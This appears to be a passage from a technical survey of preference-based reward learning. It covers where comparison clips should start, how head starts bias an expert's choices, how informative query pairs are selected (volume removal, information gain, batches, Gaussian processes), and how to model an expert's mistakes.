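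The rewording is the easiest change to adopt, but the evidence for it is weak. It had a clear effect only for partial return. In a version of the game with random tunnels, asking about decision-making lowered the match with regret from 66% to 61%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The p-values in the small experiments are too low because they were calculated as if each participant's roughly 50 answers were independent. The researchers also excluded many people for poor understanding or inattention, including 33 of the 60 in the rewording experiment. In the first teaching experiment, they excluded nine of 19 people from the untrained group but one of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may not be comparable.

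More predictable answers don't guarantee a better reward. Participants who had learned to judge by partial return followed the rule well, but the learner often failed to get a good policy from their answers. The researchers had generated most of the clips from random moves, and suspected that too few pairs showed one van reaching the destination early while the other kept driving. The results improved when they added 50 such pairs with computer-generated answers.

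## Where the clips should start

The 50 pairs added in the delivery game showed a van close enough to its destination to arrive before the clip ended, a situation that random moves seldom produce. A clip of three moves can only show squares within three moves of where it starts. The starting point matters less for a whole run, because a van that drives for long enough passes through many different situations. With clips, someone has to choose which states to show, and the expert never judges behaviour in the rest.

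### Choosing the states in advance

Wilson and colleagues point out that clips to compare have no natural source, unlike the emails a spam filter learns from. Their method therefore needs a distribution $\hat P_0$ over candidate starting states, separate from the distribution $P_0$ from which real attempts start. $\hat P_0$ should produce states that can occur and that may matter to the target policy. The designer can set lower and upper bounds for each state variable and draw uniformly within them, or use knowledge of the task to exclude some states, such as those in which the bicycle has already crashed.

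Even with crashes excluded, most combinations of the bicycle's lean, handlebar angle and their rates of change lead to a spiral from which no policy can recover. The rider's actions then have little effect, so good and bad policies produce nearly the same clip, and the expert has little basis for choosing between them. Wilson and colleagues therefore used only starting states close to balance. From there, poor policies are easy to tell from better ones, and the better ones are not rare. This helps explain why choosing the questions carefully gained so little on this task.

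### Whose knowledge goes into the distribution

Akrour and his colleagues object that somebody has to supply the knowledge needed to select interesting states. They noted in 2013 that using whole runs avoids this selection, and wrote in 2014, more sharply, that Wilson's method assumes "quite some expertise about the problem domain".

The criticism seems right about the bicycle but exaggerated as a general claim. For mountain car, defining a uniform box of starting states requires only the ends of the track and the car's top speed. Anyone who has written the simulator knows these numbers, and they don't reveal that the car must first reverse. For the bicycle, the designer has to know which states are recoverable. Most people know that a nearly upright bicycle is easier to save, but the designer of an unfamiliar machine may not know which of its states are recoverable. Starting the bicycle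 near balance also nearly reveals the goal, because the target policy is meant to keep it there.

A designer who knows less can use a wider box, but more of the draws are then wasted. Suppose the useful states cover a fifth of each variable's range. One draw in 25 is useful for mountain car, which has two variables, and one in 625 for the bicycle, which has four. If the learner asks random questions about the bicycle, the expert has to judge hundreds of pointless pairs for every useful one. Query by disagreement shifts most of this work to the computer, because two policies that fall over in the same way produce similar clips and the learner discards the question.

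However, this filter doesn't measure whether a state matters. Two policies may behave very differently in a position that no competent rider would get into. The question then passes the filter, and the expert has to work out what her target policy would do there.

### Whole runs from a single start

The task usually determines where a whole run starts, so the designer doesn't have to specify a distribution of starting states. In the 2014 experiments with Nao, a small humanoid robot, every run began in the same position. But the runs may provide little information about states far from that position.

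In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag tested a robot in a simulated grid of 25 squares. Each run lasted 300 steps, but the robot mostly visited squares near its start during the first 15 rounds and explored farther only later. After 60 answers from the expert, it had learned the target behaviour in only 75% of the repetitions. The researchers mainly blame a rough approximation in their calculations for that result, so it doesn't measure how much a fixed start hinders learning. But if a learner scores runs by the time spent in each square, it can't learn the value of an unvisited square from the expert's comparisons.

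Akrour and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that their method depends on the starting state. They expected the expert's preferences to be more informative if the pieces of behaviour were better framed, and said the challenge was to find the most relevant starting states. They proposed to keep showing whole runs but treat each as a collection of short behaviours, and have the learner try to identify the few that decide the expert's answer. In 2014 this was still a plan, but they had added the idea that the robot could ask the expert, "what is it that you don't like, my dancing or my running?"

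In the 2014 bicycle experiment, controllers tended either to fall within 300 steps or to stay up for all 30,000. A single 300-step clip that starts near balance, like Wilson's, therefore shows the expert almost everything the whole run would.

If whole runs began in different places, a poor policy's run might win because it had an easy start, and in APRIL it could then remain the standard for later comparisons. Wilson's design starts both clips in a pair from the same place and changes that place from pair to pair, so the expert sees many parts of the task and neither clip has an easier start.

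### States that can't be drawn at random

Christiano and colleagues dropped the shared start because they didn't want to assume that they could reset the system to any state. They also saw little use in random states, because most states in their tasks are unreachable. If the useful range is again a fifth of each variable's range, only about one in 95 trillion random states is useful for a robot with 20 state variables. The problem is even more obvious in an Atari game, where a screen of random pixels looks like static.

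The states that matter also lie close together in a thin part of the space. When a robot runs well, its joints move in a coordinated, repeating pattern, and joint angles chosen independently almost always fall outside it. Separate bounds on each joint therefore can't describe the pattern.

Christiano and colleagues instead cut their clips from the learner's own runs, so every clip starts in a state the learner has reached. For the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained network, so with 700 comparisons the expert judged 175 pairs of more or less random movement. As the learner improved, the clips began to show the new states it could reach.

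When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the estimated reward captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the learner sometimes avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Comparisons of early play evidently contained too little information about the situations a better player reaches.

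The learner's own runs also include hopeless states. In the pendulum task, the instructions told raters to expect many ties in which the pendulum had already fallen. Timing can also narrow the range of states that raters see. If contractors answer many questions in one burst, most of their comparisons come from the same stage of training. Christiano and colleagues suggest this as one reason training on human answers worked slightly less well than training on simulated ones in some Atari games.

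Assmus and colleagues also take clips from the learner's own runs, but draw them with a discounted probability distribution, which favours the early part of each run. This fits their goal of estimating discounted returns, in which early steps count for more.

Unreachable random states are a good reason to stop drawing starts from the box, but not necessarily to stop giving both clips the same start. A simulator that can save its state could return to a point in one of the learner's runs and produce two clips from there. This would take a little extra simulation and keep the comparison fair. It would be much harder on a physical robot. *On-board Robot Interactive Training* (Akrour et al.) reports that noise in the environment makes a robot's run hardly reproducible, even from a fixed start.

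### What the shared start does for the expert

Regret shows what the expert loses when the starts differ. Let a clip's outcome, $O$, be the rewards it collects plus the best return still attainable from its last state. If actions have predictable results, the formula for regret in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives, for clips A and B,

$$\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A) = \underbrace{(O_A - O_B)}_{\text{difference in outcome}} - \underbrace{\big(V^*(s_0^A) - V^*(s_0^B)\big)}_{\text{A's head start}}.$$

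If both clips start in the same state, neither has a head start, and the expert can compare the outcomes without knowing how good that state was. If they start in different states, she has to estimate the value of both states and correct for the difference. Otherwise, she will credit the behavior in one clip for an advantage that came from its starting state.

The robot in the earlier example receives −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. In clip A, it starts four steps from the goal and takes two steps in the wrong direction. In clip B, it starts 20 steps from the goal and takes two steps towards it.

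| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from the goal at the start | 4 | 20 |
| Steps from the goal at the end | 6 | 18 |
| Reward in the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Outcome | −8 | −20 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

An expert who judges by regret picks B about 98% of the time. An expert who looks only at the outcome almost always picks A, because the robot in A is still much closer to the goal. If both clips had started 20 steps from the goal, A's outcome would have been −24, and both experts would have preferred B by a margin of 4.

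*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* assumes that both clips in a pair start in the same state. Its figures for how often people choose the lower-regret clip may therefore be too high for pairs whose clips start in different states.

Christiano and colleagues tried to deal with head starts by telling their Atari raters not to worry about how the player had got into its situation, for instance whether it had more lives or had reached a later level. Raters were to treat a clip as average play if the player was already dead when it began, but as definitely bad if it showed the player dying.

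These rules can't remove a head start that produces reward during the clip. A Pong clip may begin with the ball already past the opponent's paddle, so that the learner scores whatever it does next. Raters should still prefer this clip, because their instructions are to pick the one in which "better things happen". That does little harm if the learner is estimating a reward, since winning a point is good however it came about, and reinforcement learning can later identify which shots led to it. But if the learner uses the answers to judge actions directly, it may credit whatever the paddle was doing when the point was scored.

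Different starts even have an advantage for a learner that estimates rewards. Suppose a robot works in two rooms, and both clips in every pair stay in the same room. If the expert judges by summed rewards, adding a constant to all the rewards in one room changes none of her answers, so the learner can't tell which room is better. A pair with one clip from each room can settle this, and so can a pair that starts at the door, if one clip goes through and the other doesn't.

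Christiano and colleagues didn't test pairs with a shared start, so their experiments don't show how much confusion the different starts caused. On the simulated robots, human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as those of a program that added up the true rewards and so made no errors because of a head start. This suggests that all the raters' mistakes together, including any about starting states, reduced the value of their answers by at most about half. The robot tasks may make mistakes about starting states easy to avoid, because a viewer can see how fast a robot is moving without knowing where it started.

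### The states in demonstrations and recorded data

Expert demonstrations cover a narrow set of states. A skilled cyclist stays nearly upright, so her runs include few recoveries from a large lean. A learner that rides slightly worse will lean further and reach states that are missing from her runs. The learner's own early runs contain many falls and hardly any good riding.

Many recent methods take their clips from recorded data that mix good and bad behaviour. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes the standard version, in which the expert compares fixed-length clips from a static collection of runs and the learner cannot interact further with the environment. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses two common types of collection for simulated walking and running. One is half expert runs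 and half runs by a partly trained policy. The other contains the runs that a learner stored while becoming partly competent, so it has many more beginner's mistakes and no expert runs.

*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik et al., 2026) uses equal amounts of data from four policies, ranging from poor to good, saved at different stages of training. Other researchers often imitate weaker operators by adding random noise to an expert's actions. Taranovic and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because a less skilled person tends to perform worse throughout a clip instead of slipping at random moments. This probably affects coverage too, since a consistent mistake can take a robot much further from the expert's path than small random slips that partly cancel out.

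Whoever records the data now does the job of Wilson's designer, and Akrour's criticism applies with more force. A collection that is half expert runs contains a great deal of information about how to perform the task, which a box of plausible states does not. Taranovic and colleagues tested their method on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door. With the data from 500 comparisons, it succeeded in 78% of attempts, and plain copying of the recorded actions succeeded in 57%. With 50 comparisons, the figures were about 51% and 46%. Much of the skill was evidently in the recordings already, and the number of comparisons doesn't include the effort of producing those recordings.

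*OPRIDE* (2026) bounds the learner's shortfall, with one part of the bound for the limited amount of data and another for the limited number of comparisons. Recorded data reduce the comparison part by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ relative to learning without them, which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99, because the recordings already show how the environment responds to actions. But extra answers from the expert can't reduce the data part.

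Unlike Christiano's clips, a fixed collection also can't include the new states the learner reaches as it trains. Taranovic and colleagues therefore limit how far the learned policy can move from the recorded behaviour. With 500 comparisons, the policy did best when each update used the equivalent of only about 10% of the clips, but with 50 it needed to use a larger share and stay closer to the recordings.

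The clips in such a collection generally start in different states. Taranovic and colleagues pair a clip from the first half of their pool with one from the second. In most of their experiments, the different starts couldn't mislead the simulated expert, because it judged every action by how likely the best policy was to take it in that state. They could mislead people, so a smaller test with ten volunteers is more informative. Each volunteer compared 50 pairs on each of two tasks, and the researchers trained a separate policy on each person's answers. Policies trained with the two versions of their method pressed a button in 56% and 57% of attempts and opened a door in 82% and 86%. Copying succeeded in 45% of attempts with the button and 74% with the door, so the volunteers' answers were useful despite the different starts, at least on two simple tasks where progress is easy to see.

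## Which pairs to show the expert

A collection of 1,000 clips contains almost 500,000 possible pairs, and Taranovic's volunteers judged only 50 per task. Many pairs teach the learner very little, because it can already predict the answer or the expert can hardly tell the clips apart. Query by disagreement, expected belief change and APRIL's expected utility of selection are ways to find better pairs. Most later methods are based on how much information an answer can contain.

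### At most one bit per answer

The answer to a comparison carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, and this sets a minimum for the number of questions. Suppose the expert scores runs by a weighted sum of $d$ features and never makes a mistake. Doubling all her weights would change none of her answers, so the learner can only discover the direction of $w$. The possible directions form the surface of a sphere, which has $d-1$ dimensions. To find the right one to within a distance $e$ on a sphere of radius 1, the learner has to distinguish roughly $(1/e)^{d-1}$ small patches. Each answer can at best halve the number of patches left, so it needs about

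$$(d-1)\log_2\frac{1}{e}$$

answers. For ten features and a precision of 0.1, that is $9 \times 3.3$, or about 30.

Real people need to answer more questions than the formula gives. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018), ten people answered questions about a simulated car described by four features. The formula gives ten perfect answers for a precision of 0.1, but the learned driving looked safe and sensible only after about 70 real answers.

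Random questions become less informative as the learner narrows down the possible directions. Each question defines a plane through the centre of the sphere, and an error-free answer rules out the directions on one side. With two features, the sphere is a circle. Once the remaining directions span one degree, only about one random question in 180 divides them, whereas a well-chosen question halves them every time.

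### Volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues proposed a widely used rule for choosing the cut in 2017. After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every candidate $w$ by the probability of that answer under $w$. Until the learner rescales the results, they add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the volume removed. As Bıyık and Sadigh write the rule, the learner looks for the pair that removes the most even if the expert gives the less helpful answer:

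$$\max_{A,B}\ \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(\text{A preferred} \mid w)],\ \ \mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(\text{B preferred} \mid w)]\big\}.$$

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the score can't exceed 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 whenever the average prediction is 50:50. The pair makes an excellent question if half the candidates give A a probability near 1 and the other half give B a probability near 1. But the average is also 50:50 when every candidate gives A and B equal probability, and then the expert's answer is worthless.

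Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that showing the expert the same run twice gets the highest possible score under volume removal. (Their printed proof averages the squared probabilities, whereas the rule squares the averages, but the conclusion holds either way.) This useless pair even scores higher than an informative one whose average prediction is 60:40. Volume removal still works fairly well in practice because, according to the paper, the numerical search usually gets stuck before it finds the true optimum. But the search can still end up at nearly identical pairs. For example, if a robot might move at anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, the expert may have to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

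### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the pair whose answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty about $w$ the most. If $\bar p$ is the average probability that she picks A, the expected reduction in bits is

$$I = h(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[h(P(\text{A preferred} \mid w))\big], \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the expert's answer. The term after the minus sign is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the expert's weights, because she might still hesitate or make a mistake. A good question is therefore one that the expert can answer easily but whose answer the learner finds hard to predict.

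Suppose a robot carries plates, and the expert cares about its speed and its distance from obstacles. The learner assigns equal probability to the weight pairs (3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 3), where the first number is the weight on speed. If A is one unit faster and B keeps one unit more distance, then under (2, 1) A's reward is higher than B's by $2 - 1 = 1$, and the Bradley-Terry model gives a probability of 0.73 that the expert chooses A.

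| Pair | Probability of A under the four candidates | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same run twice | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A 1 unit faster, B 1 unit more distance | 0.95, 0.73, 0.27, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| A 2 units faster, B 2 units more distance | 1.00, 0.88, 0.12, 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| A 1 unit better on both | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |

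If the expert picks A in the second row, the learner multiplies each candidate's probability of 0.25 by that candidate's number in the table and rescales. The four probabilities become 0.48, 0.37, 0.13 and 0.02, and the learner's uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1.56. If the two runs in a pair are identical, the learner multiplies all four probabilities by the same number, so rescaling returns them to 0.25. The same happens in the last row, where the question is very easy but all four candidates predict the same answer.

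Volume removal can't distinguish the first three rows. Information gain favours the third because the expert is less likely to make a mistake when the difference is larger. This depends on the noise model, which may underestimate how often the expert makes mistakes on pairs with large differences. Two runs that differ in six ways could be harder to compare than two that differ in one. Bıyık and colleagues also tried adding a penalty term that favours pairs with one dominant difference.

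Fifteen people answered questions on two simulated tasks (driving a car and tossing an object into a basket), and 12 people did so on a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half chosen by information gain and half by volume removal, in random order, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that choosing had been easy. The ratings were higher for information gain on all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal also produced more pairs that people said they could not tell apart, and this difference was significant on the simulated tasks. On those two tasks, people preferred the final behaviour learned through information gain (p < 0.05).

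The learner can also use this measure to decide when to stop. It should stop once no remaining question is expected to provide enough information to justify the expert's time. The designer has to decide how many bits justify a minute of that time, and the right number isn't obvious.

A learner that maximizes information gain plans only one question ahead. The 2019 paper claims a guarantee that this loses little compared with the best possible sequence of questions. But Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, including Bıyık, write in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) that no guarantee is known. The 2019 proof relies on a question adding less information the later it is asked. That is true for a list of questions fixed in advance, but not necessarily when the learner chooses each question based on earlier answers.

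### Choosing ten questions at a time

Finding the best question can take longer than answering it. In Bıyık and Sadigh's tests, the learner took between 79 and 189 seconds to produce each question while the expert waited. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) reports that participants in another study complained about such delays. If the learner chooses ten questions at once, it updates its estimate only after every tenth answer, and several people can answer at the same time. With this approach, each question took four to six seconds in the 2018 paper and about three in the 2024 paper, compared with 36 to 146 in the 2024 paper when the learner chose questions one at a time. For the driving task, four minutes of computing would produce six or seven questions chosen one at a time, or about 80 chosen in batches.

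The ten highest-scoring pairs would make a poor batch because they tend to be near-duplicates. Checking every possible batch is also impossible, because even after narrowing 500,000 random pairs down to the best 200, there are about $2 \times 10^{16}$ ways to choose ten. One shortcut, successive elimination, repeatedly drops the less informative of the two most similar pairs until ten are left.

The 2024 paper's preferred method scores a batch with a determinant, which is large when the questions are informative and different from each other. In the simplest version, two questions with information gains $q_1$ and $q_2$ and a similarity $S$ between 0 and 1 score

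$$q_1^2\, q_2^2\,(1 - S^2).$$

Two questions worth 0.5 bits each, with a similarity of 0.9, together score about 0.012. Two questions worth 0.4 bits each score twice as much if their similarity is 0.2. The learner builds the batch one question at a time, each time adding the one that raises the score most. This method beat the other batch methods on four of five simulated tasks. Successive elimination did best on the fifth, a lunar landing.

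When questions are chosen in batches of ten, nine of them don't take the latest answers into account. Bıyık and Sadigh's guarantee for successive elimination allows for up to ten times as many questions, but only because it assumes that those nine contribute nothing. Choosing questions one at a time needed the fewest answers in their simplest simulation, but it did worse than batches on the lunar landing and tossing tasks. The single-question method searched through all possible movements and got stuck at poor pairs, while the batch methods picked from a prepared list. Both papers acknowledge that the list also accounts for some of the time saved, so the waiting times don't measure the effect of batches alone.

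### Rewards that aren't weighted sums

All the methods so far in this section assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which is a severe restriction if the best value of a feature lies in the middle of its range. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, demonstrated this with a robot that played a kind of mini-golf and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. A weighted sum can favour harder or softer shots, and shots aimed further left or right, but the highest-scoring shot is always at an extreme, so it can never favour a target in the middle.

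They replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, which treats the reward as an unknown smooth function. Runs with similar features $\Psi$ probably have similar rewards, and the expected similarity falls with distance, roughly as $e^{-\theta \lVert \Psi_A - \Psi_B \rVert^2}$. After some answers, the model gives an estimated reward and an uncertainty for every run, including runs the expert hasn't judged. The learner again chooses questions by information gain. When it estimates the same reward for both runs, the gain is approximately

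$$1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 2g/(\pi \ln 2\,\sigma^2)}},$$

where $g$ is the variance of its estimate of the difference in reward and $\sigma$ is the size of the expert's errors. For two identical runs, $g$ is zero and so is the gain. If $g = \sigma^2$, the answer is worth 0.28 bits, and if $g = 10\sigma^2$, it is worth 0.69.

Ten people assigned points to eight golf targets, whose positions the robot wasn't given, and answered 15 questions for each of three methods. The researchers shuffled these questions together with five random pairs used as a test. Afterwards, each person rated the best shot according to each method.

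| Method | Correct predictions | Rating of final shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen pairs | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random pairs | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum, chosen pairs | 62% | 3.4 |

The final shots were better on average when a Gaussian process learned from random questions than when a simpler model, which couldn't represent the goal, learned from chosen ones. However, the researchers designed the task to expose the simpler model's weakness. In simulations where the true reward was a weighted sum, the simpler model learned faster, although the Gaussian process caught up. Gaussian processes also become slow when there are many features, and someone still has to choose those features.

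### Asking only about what changes behaviour

Suppose the plate-carrying robot's reward has a third weight, for spilling water, but the robot will only ever carry dry plates. A question about spilling may have a high information gain without affecting what the robot does. APRIL's criterion rules out such questions because an answer counts only if it may lead to a better run. Ellis and colleagues generalise the idea by letting the designer supply a function $f(w, w')$ that measures how similar the behaviour produced by two candidate rewards is.

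For each possible pair of runs, the learner considers both answers and how each would change its posterior. It then estimates how similar two candidates drawn from the new posterior would be, and chooses the question with the highest expected similarity:

$$\max_{A,B} \sum_{y \in \{\text{A},\text{B}\}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[P(y \mid w)\,P(y \mid w')\,f(w,w')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[P(y \mid w)\big]}.$$

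All the averages use the learner's posterior before it asks the question, so it can draw one set of candidate rewards and reuse it for every pair. The function $f$ might measure whether two rewards predict the same answers or rank a set of runs similarly. Information gain is the special case in which $f$ is the logarithm of the candidate's posterior probability.

The paper tests the method on tasks where a reward learned in one setting is used in another. In one experiment, the learner asked about a Sawyer robot arm feeding a patient, but the reward was for a Jaco arm. In another, it learned a measure of writing quality from comparisons of Reddit comments about pets and applied it to comments about philosophy. The new criterion beat information gain in both experiments and in an artificial task with 15 features.

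These results show that it helps to know where the reward will apply. The new criterion had examples from the target setting and information gain didn't, so the results are weaker evidence about how the two compare when training and use are alike. Programs gave all the answers, about 95% of which agreed with the true reward. Choosing $f$ isn't straightforward either. On the Reddit task, the version designed to predict answers eventually beat the version designed to match rankings, even when both were scored on rankings.

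### Neural networks and disagreement

A neural reward network may have thousands of weights, too many for the sampling methods that work with ten. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained several networks on different samples of the answers and showed people the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation, and when they tested the method with one part switched off at a time, they found that choosing pairs this way did worse on some tasks than choosing them at random.

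Choosing pairs by disagreement can fail in the same way as volume removal. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes a version in which the learner records only which clip each network favours. Suppose five networks give probabilities of 0.51, 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48 that the expert prefers clip A. They split three to two, the largest possible disagreement, although all five probabilities are close to 0.5. If the probabilities were 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the split would be only four to one, but the expert's answer would provide about 0.38 bits of information on average instead of almost none. Comparing the probabilities themselves fixes this, but it doesn't help if all the networks have learned the same mistake, because then they agree where the learner most needs to ask a question.

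Zhou and Biyik try to get a better estimate of the uncertainty without training several networks. Their networks have more than 4,000 weights, but they let the weights vary in only 200 directions:

$$\theta = Mz + \theta_*.$$

Here $\theta_*$ is the network's weights after brief training on eight answered comparisons, and $z$ is a list of 200 numbers. The columns of the matrix $M$ are the main directions in which the weights moved during that training. The learner keeps a bell-shaped distribution over $z$ and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter. An unexpected answer shifts the estimate more than an expected one. The learner can then draw 100 networks from the distribution and use them to calculate the information gain of each pair.

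On 12 simulated tasks with 60 questions each, the new method was about five times faster than training five separate networks, and it predicted held-out answers better. But hardly any of the improvement came from choosing which pairs to show. On the paper's measure of learning speed, chosen pairs beat random pairs by 0.12 for the separate networks and by only 0.01 for the new method (p = 0.08). The new method with random pairs still scored about 0.04 higher than the separate networks with chosen pairs.

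One possible reason is that 60 answers contain at most 60 bits, which is very little for estimating 200 numbers, so the learner may never have reached the stage at which random questions become wasteful. The criterion for choosing questions also mattered. When the researchers chose them by disagreement or by the learner's uncertainty about the answer, the new method did no better than with random pairs.

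Zhou and Biyik also used comparisons that crowdworkers had made for an earlier project. None of the five methods they tested did better with chosen pairs than with random ones, and none predicted the answers well. They think this is because the workers had different preferences, while their method is built to learn those of one person. Such differences would also make it harder to choose useful pairs. If half the workers like fast running and the other half like smooth running, the answer to a question about speed depends on which worker gets it. The learner may keep choosing such questions because it treats disagreement between workers as uncertainty that more answers would reduce.

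How good random pairs look also depends on the test. Bıyık and colleagues noticed in 2020 that most randomly generated runs are dull, such as a car edging back and forth. If the test uses similar runs, random pairs can do as well as chosen ones or better, because they cover what the test measures. Bıyık's team therefore tested on a deliberately varied set of runs.

Even a varied test of predictions doesn't show how well a robot will behave. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all five methods produced about equally good behaviour, whether the learner selected its questions or drew them at random.

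## Allowing for the expert's mistakes

Even a well-chosen question can get a wrong answer. Akrour and colleagues argued in 2014 that wrong answers are most likely at the beginning and end of training. At first, all the robot's runs are bad, and an expert who sees none as better than the others may answer carelessly. Later, all the runs are good, and she has to pick out small differences. Either way, she gets little in return for her effort, which may make her answers even less consistent, so the robot learns less from them.

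By the end of a long run, the expert may also have forgotten how it began. Taranovic and colleagues use short clips partly because they consider it hard to get reliable preferences about long runs.

### Mistakes on close calls

Interactive Bayesian Policy Search, the method that Akrour and colleagues published in 2013, uses a noise model in which the expert makes mistakes only when two runs are close. Let $z = w \cdot (\psi(\tau_A) - \psi(\tau_B))$ be the true difference in utility between runs A and B, and let $\delta$ be the threshold above which she always answers correctly. Then

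$$P(\text{A preferred} \mid z, \delta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z \ge \delta \\ \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{z}{2\delta} & \text{if } -\delta < z < \delta \\ 0 & \text{if } z \le -\delta. \end{cases}$$

Akrour and colleagues call this the ridge model. If the runs are equally good, the expert picks each one 50% of the time. If A is better by half the threshold, she picks it 75% of the time.

The threshold is unknown, so Akrour and colleagues give each answer its own, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum $M$. If the learner instead assumed a single fixed value, one large mistake by the expert might stop it from ever finding weights that explain her other answers. Using separate thresholds makes learning slower if the expert is in fact consistent, but it works better if she changes her mind or if several people take turns.

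To predict an answer, the learner averages over the possible thresholds. Suppose $z$ lies between 0 and $M$. For thresholds below $z$ the expert is certain to pick A, and for thresholds above $z$ the sloping part of the model applies:

$$\frac{1}{M}\left[\int_0^{z} 1\, d\delta + \int_z^{M} \left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2\delta}\right) d\delta\right] = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2M}\left(1 + \ln\frac{M}{z}\right).$$

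For negative $z$, the logarithm uses $|z|$. If the learner considers all weight vectors of length 1 equally likely beforehand, its posterior after $n$ answers is

$$P(w \mid D) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left[\frac{1}{2} + \frac{z_i(w)}{2M}\left(1 + \ln\frac{M}{|z_i(w)|}\right)\right],$$

where $z_i(w)$ is the utility of the run she picked minus that of the run she rejected, according to $w$, and cannot go beyond $M$ or $-M$. The thresholds have disappeared from the formula, so a robot with little computing power can evaluate it quickly for any $w$. It still has to try many values of $w$ (50,000 in one experiment).

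The table compares this averaged model, with $M = 1$, to the logistic and probit models. The other two curves are scaled to match it at a difference of 0.25, so that their shapes can be compared.

| True difference in utility | Averaged ridge | Logistic | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
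| 1 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.9996 |

The curves are similar, but the averaged ridge rises more steeply near zero and reaches exactly 1 when the difference is $M$. An answer that contradicts a candidate $w$ by $M$ or more therefore rules that candidate out permanently, so setting $M$ too low is risky. But $M$ is easier to interpret than the probit model's $\sigma$, because it is the largest difference in utility that the expert could get wrong.

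Mistakes also complicate the choice of questions, since the proof that the best offer is the best question assumes an expert who makes none. Akrour and colleagues showed that a learner can ignore mistakes when choosing a pair, as long as it allows for them when updating its posterior. If the learner is free to choose both runs, this lowers expected utility by at most about $M/20$. The loss is small because the expert rarely makes mistakes when the runs differ greatly in utility, and her more common mistakes, between runs of similar utility, lose little. The average loss is greatest, at about $0.05M$, when the runs differ by about $0.28M$ and she picks the worse one 18% of the time.

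### Wrong answers on real robots

In one of the five e-puck lessons in the 2013 paper, the researcher answered the third question wrongly, preferring a run that had spent significantly less time at the goal. The weight on the state "nothing in sight" then rose above all the others, so the robot's estimate led it away from its target. The next answer corrected the estimate. This quick recovery is encouraging, but the robot had only 16 weights to correct.

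In 2014, Akrour and colleagues taught the humanoid robot Nao to reach a target posture, such as a raised hand. Each run lasted ten steps, with three possible actions at each step. With 13 states, the robot needed an average of 10 answers from the expert over five repetitions, and with 20 states it needed 24. Reaching the target in the 20-state version took at least ten actions, so a run had to be perfect to succeed. The robot had estimated the effects of its actions beforehand from 1,000 random trials, which required no answers from the expert.

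In a simulated grid world with 25 squares, learning took about 30 answers from the expert. Akrour and colleagues attribute this fairly slow learning to how they described the runs. The description records the time spent in each square but not which squares are adjacent, so learning that one square is valuable doesn't help the learner judge its neighbours.

### Why distrust leads to more mistakes

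The researchers also used the grid world to study what happens when the learner misjudges the expert. A program played the expert, with a true $M$ of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The learner assumed either the same value or a larger one, and when it assumed a larger one, it underestimated the expert.

A learner that underestimates the expert's reliability learns less from each answer. Suppose she prefers run A, and one candidate $w$ puts A ahead by 0.2 while another puts it behind by 0.2. With $M = 0.25$, her answer favours the first candidate by about 92 to 1. With $M = 1$, the ratio is only about 3.2 to 1, and the learner needs four such answers to become as confident as one answer makes it with $M = 0.25$.

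The simulated expert also made more mistakes when the learner was set to expect more mistakes from her, although her true $M$ was the same. Her error rate depends on the pairs she sees as well as on her ability. A learner that expects many mistakes updates slowly, so it keeps showing her poor runs that are hard to tell apart. She misjudges more of these, and her wrong answers slow the learner further. A learner that expects few mistakes from a competent expert soon finds better runs, whose differences are clearer. Akrour and colleagues conclude that a good start matters a great deal.

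The expert's true ability still mattered more than the ability the learner assumed. The learner learned faster from an expert with a true $M$ of 0.25, even when it assumed an $M$ of 1, than from an expert with a true $M$ of 0.5 when it assumed the correct value.

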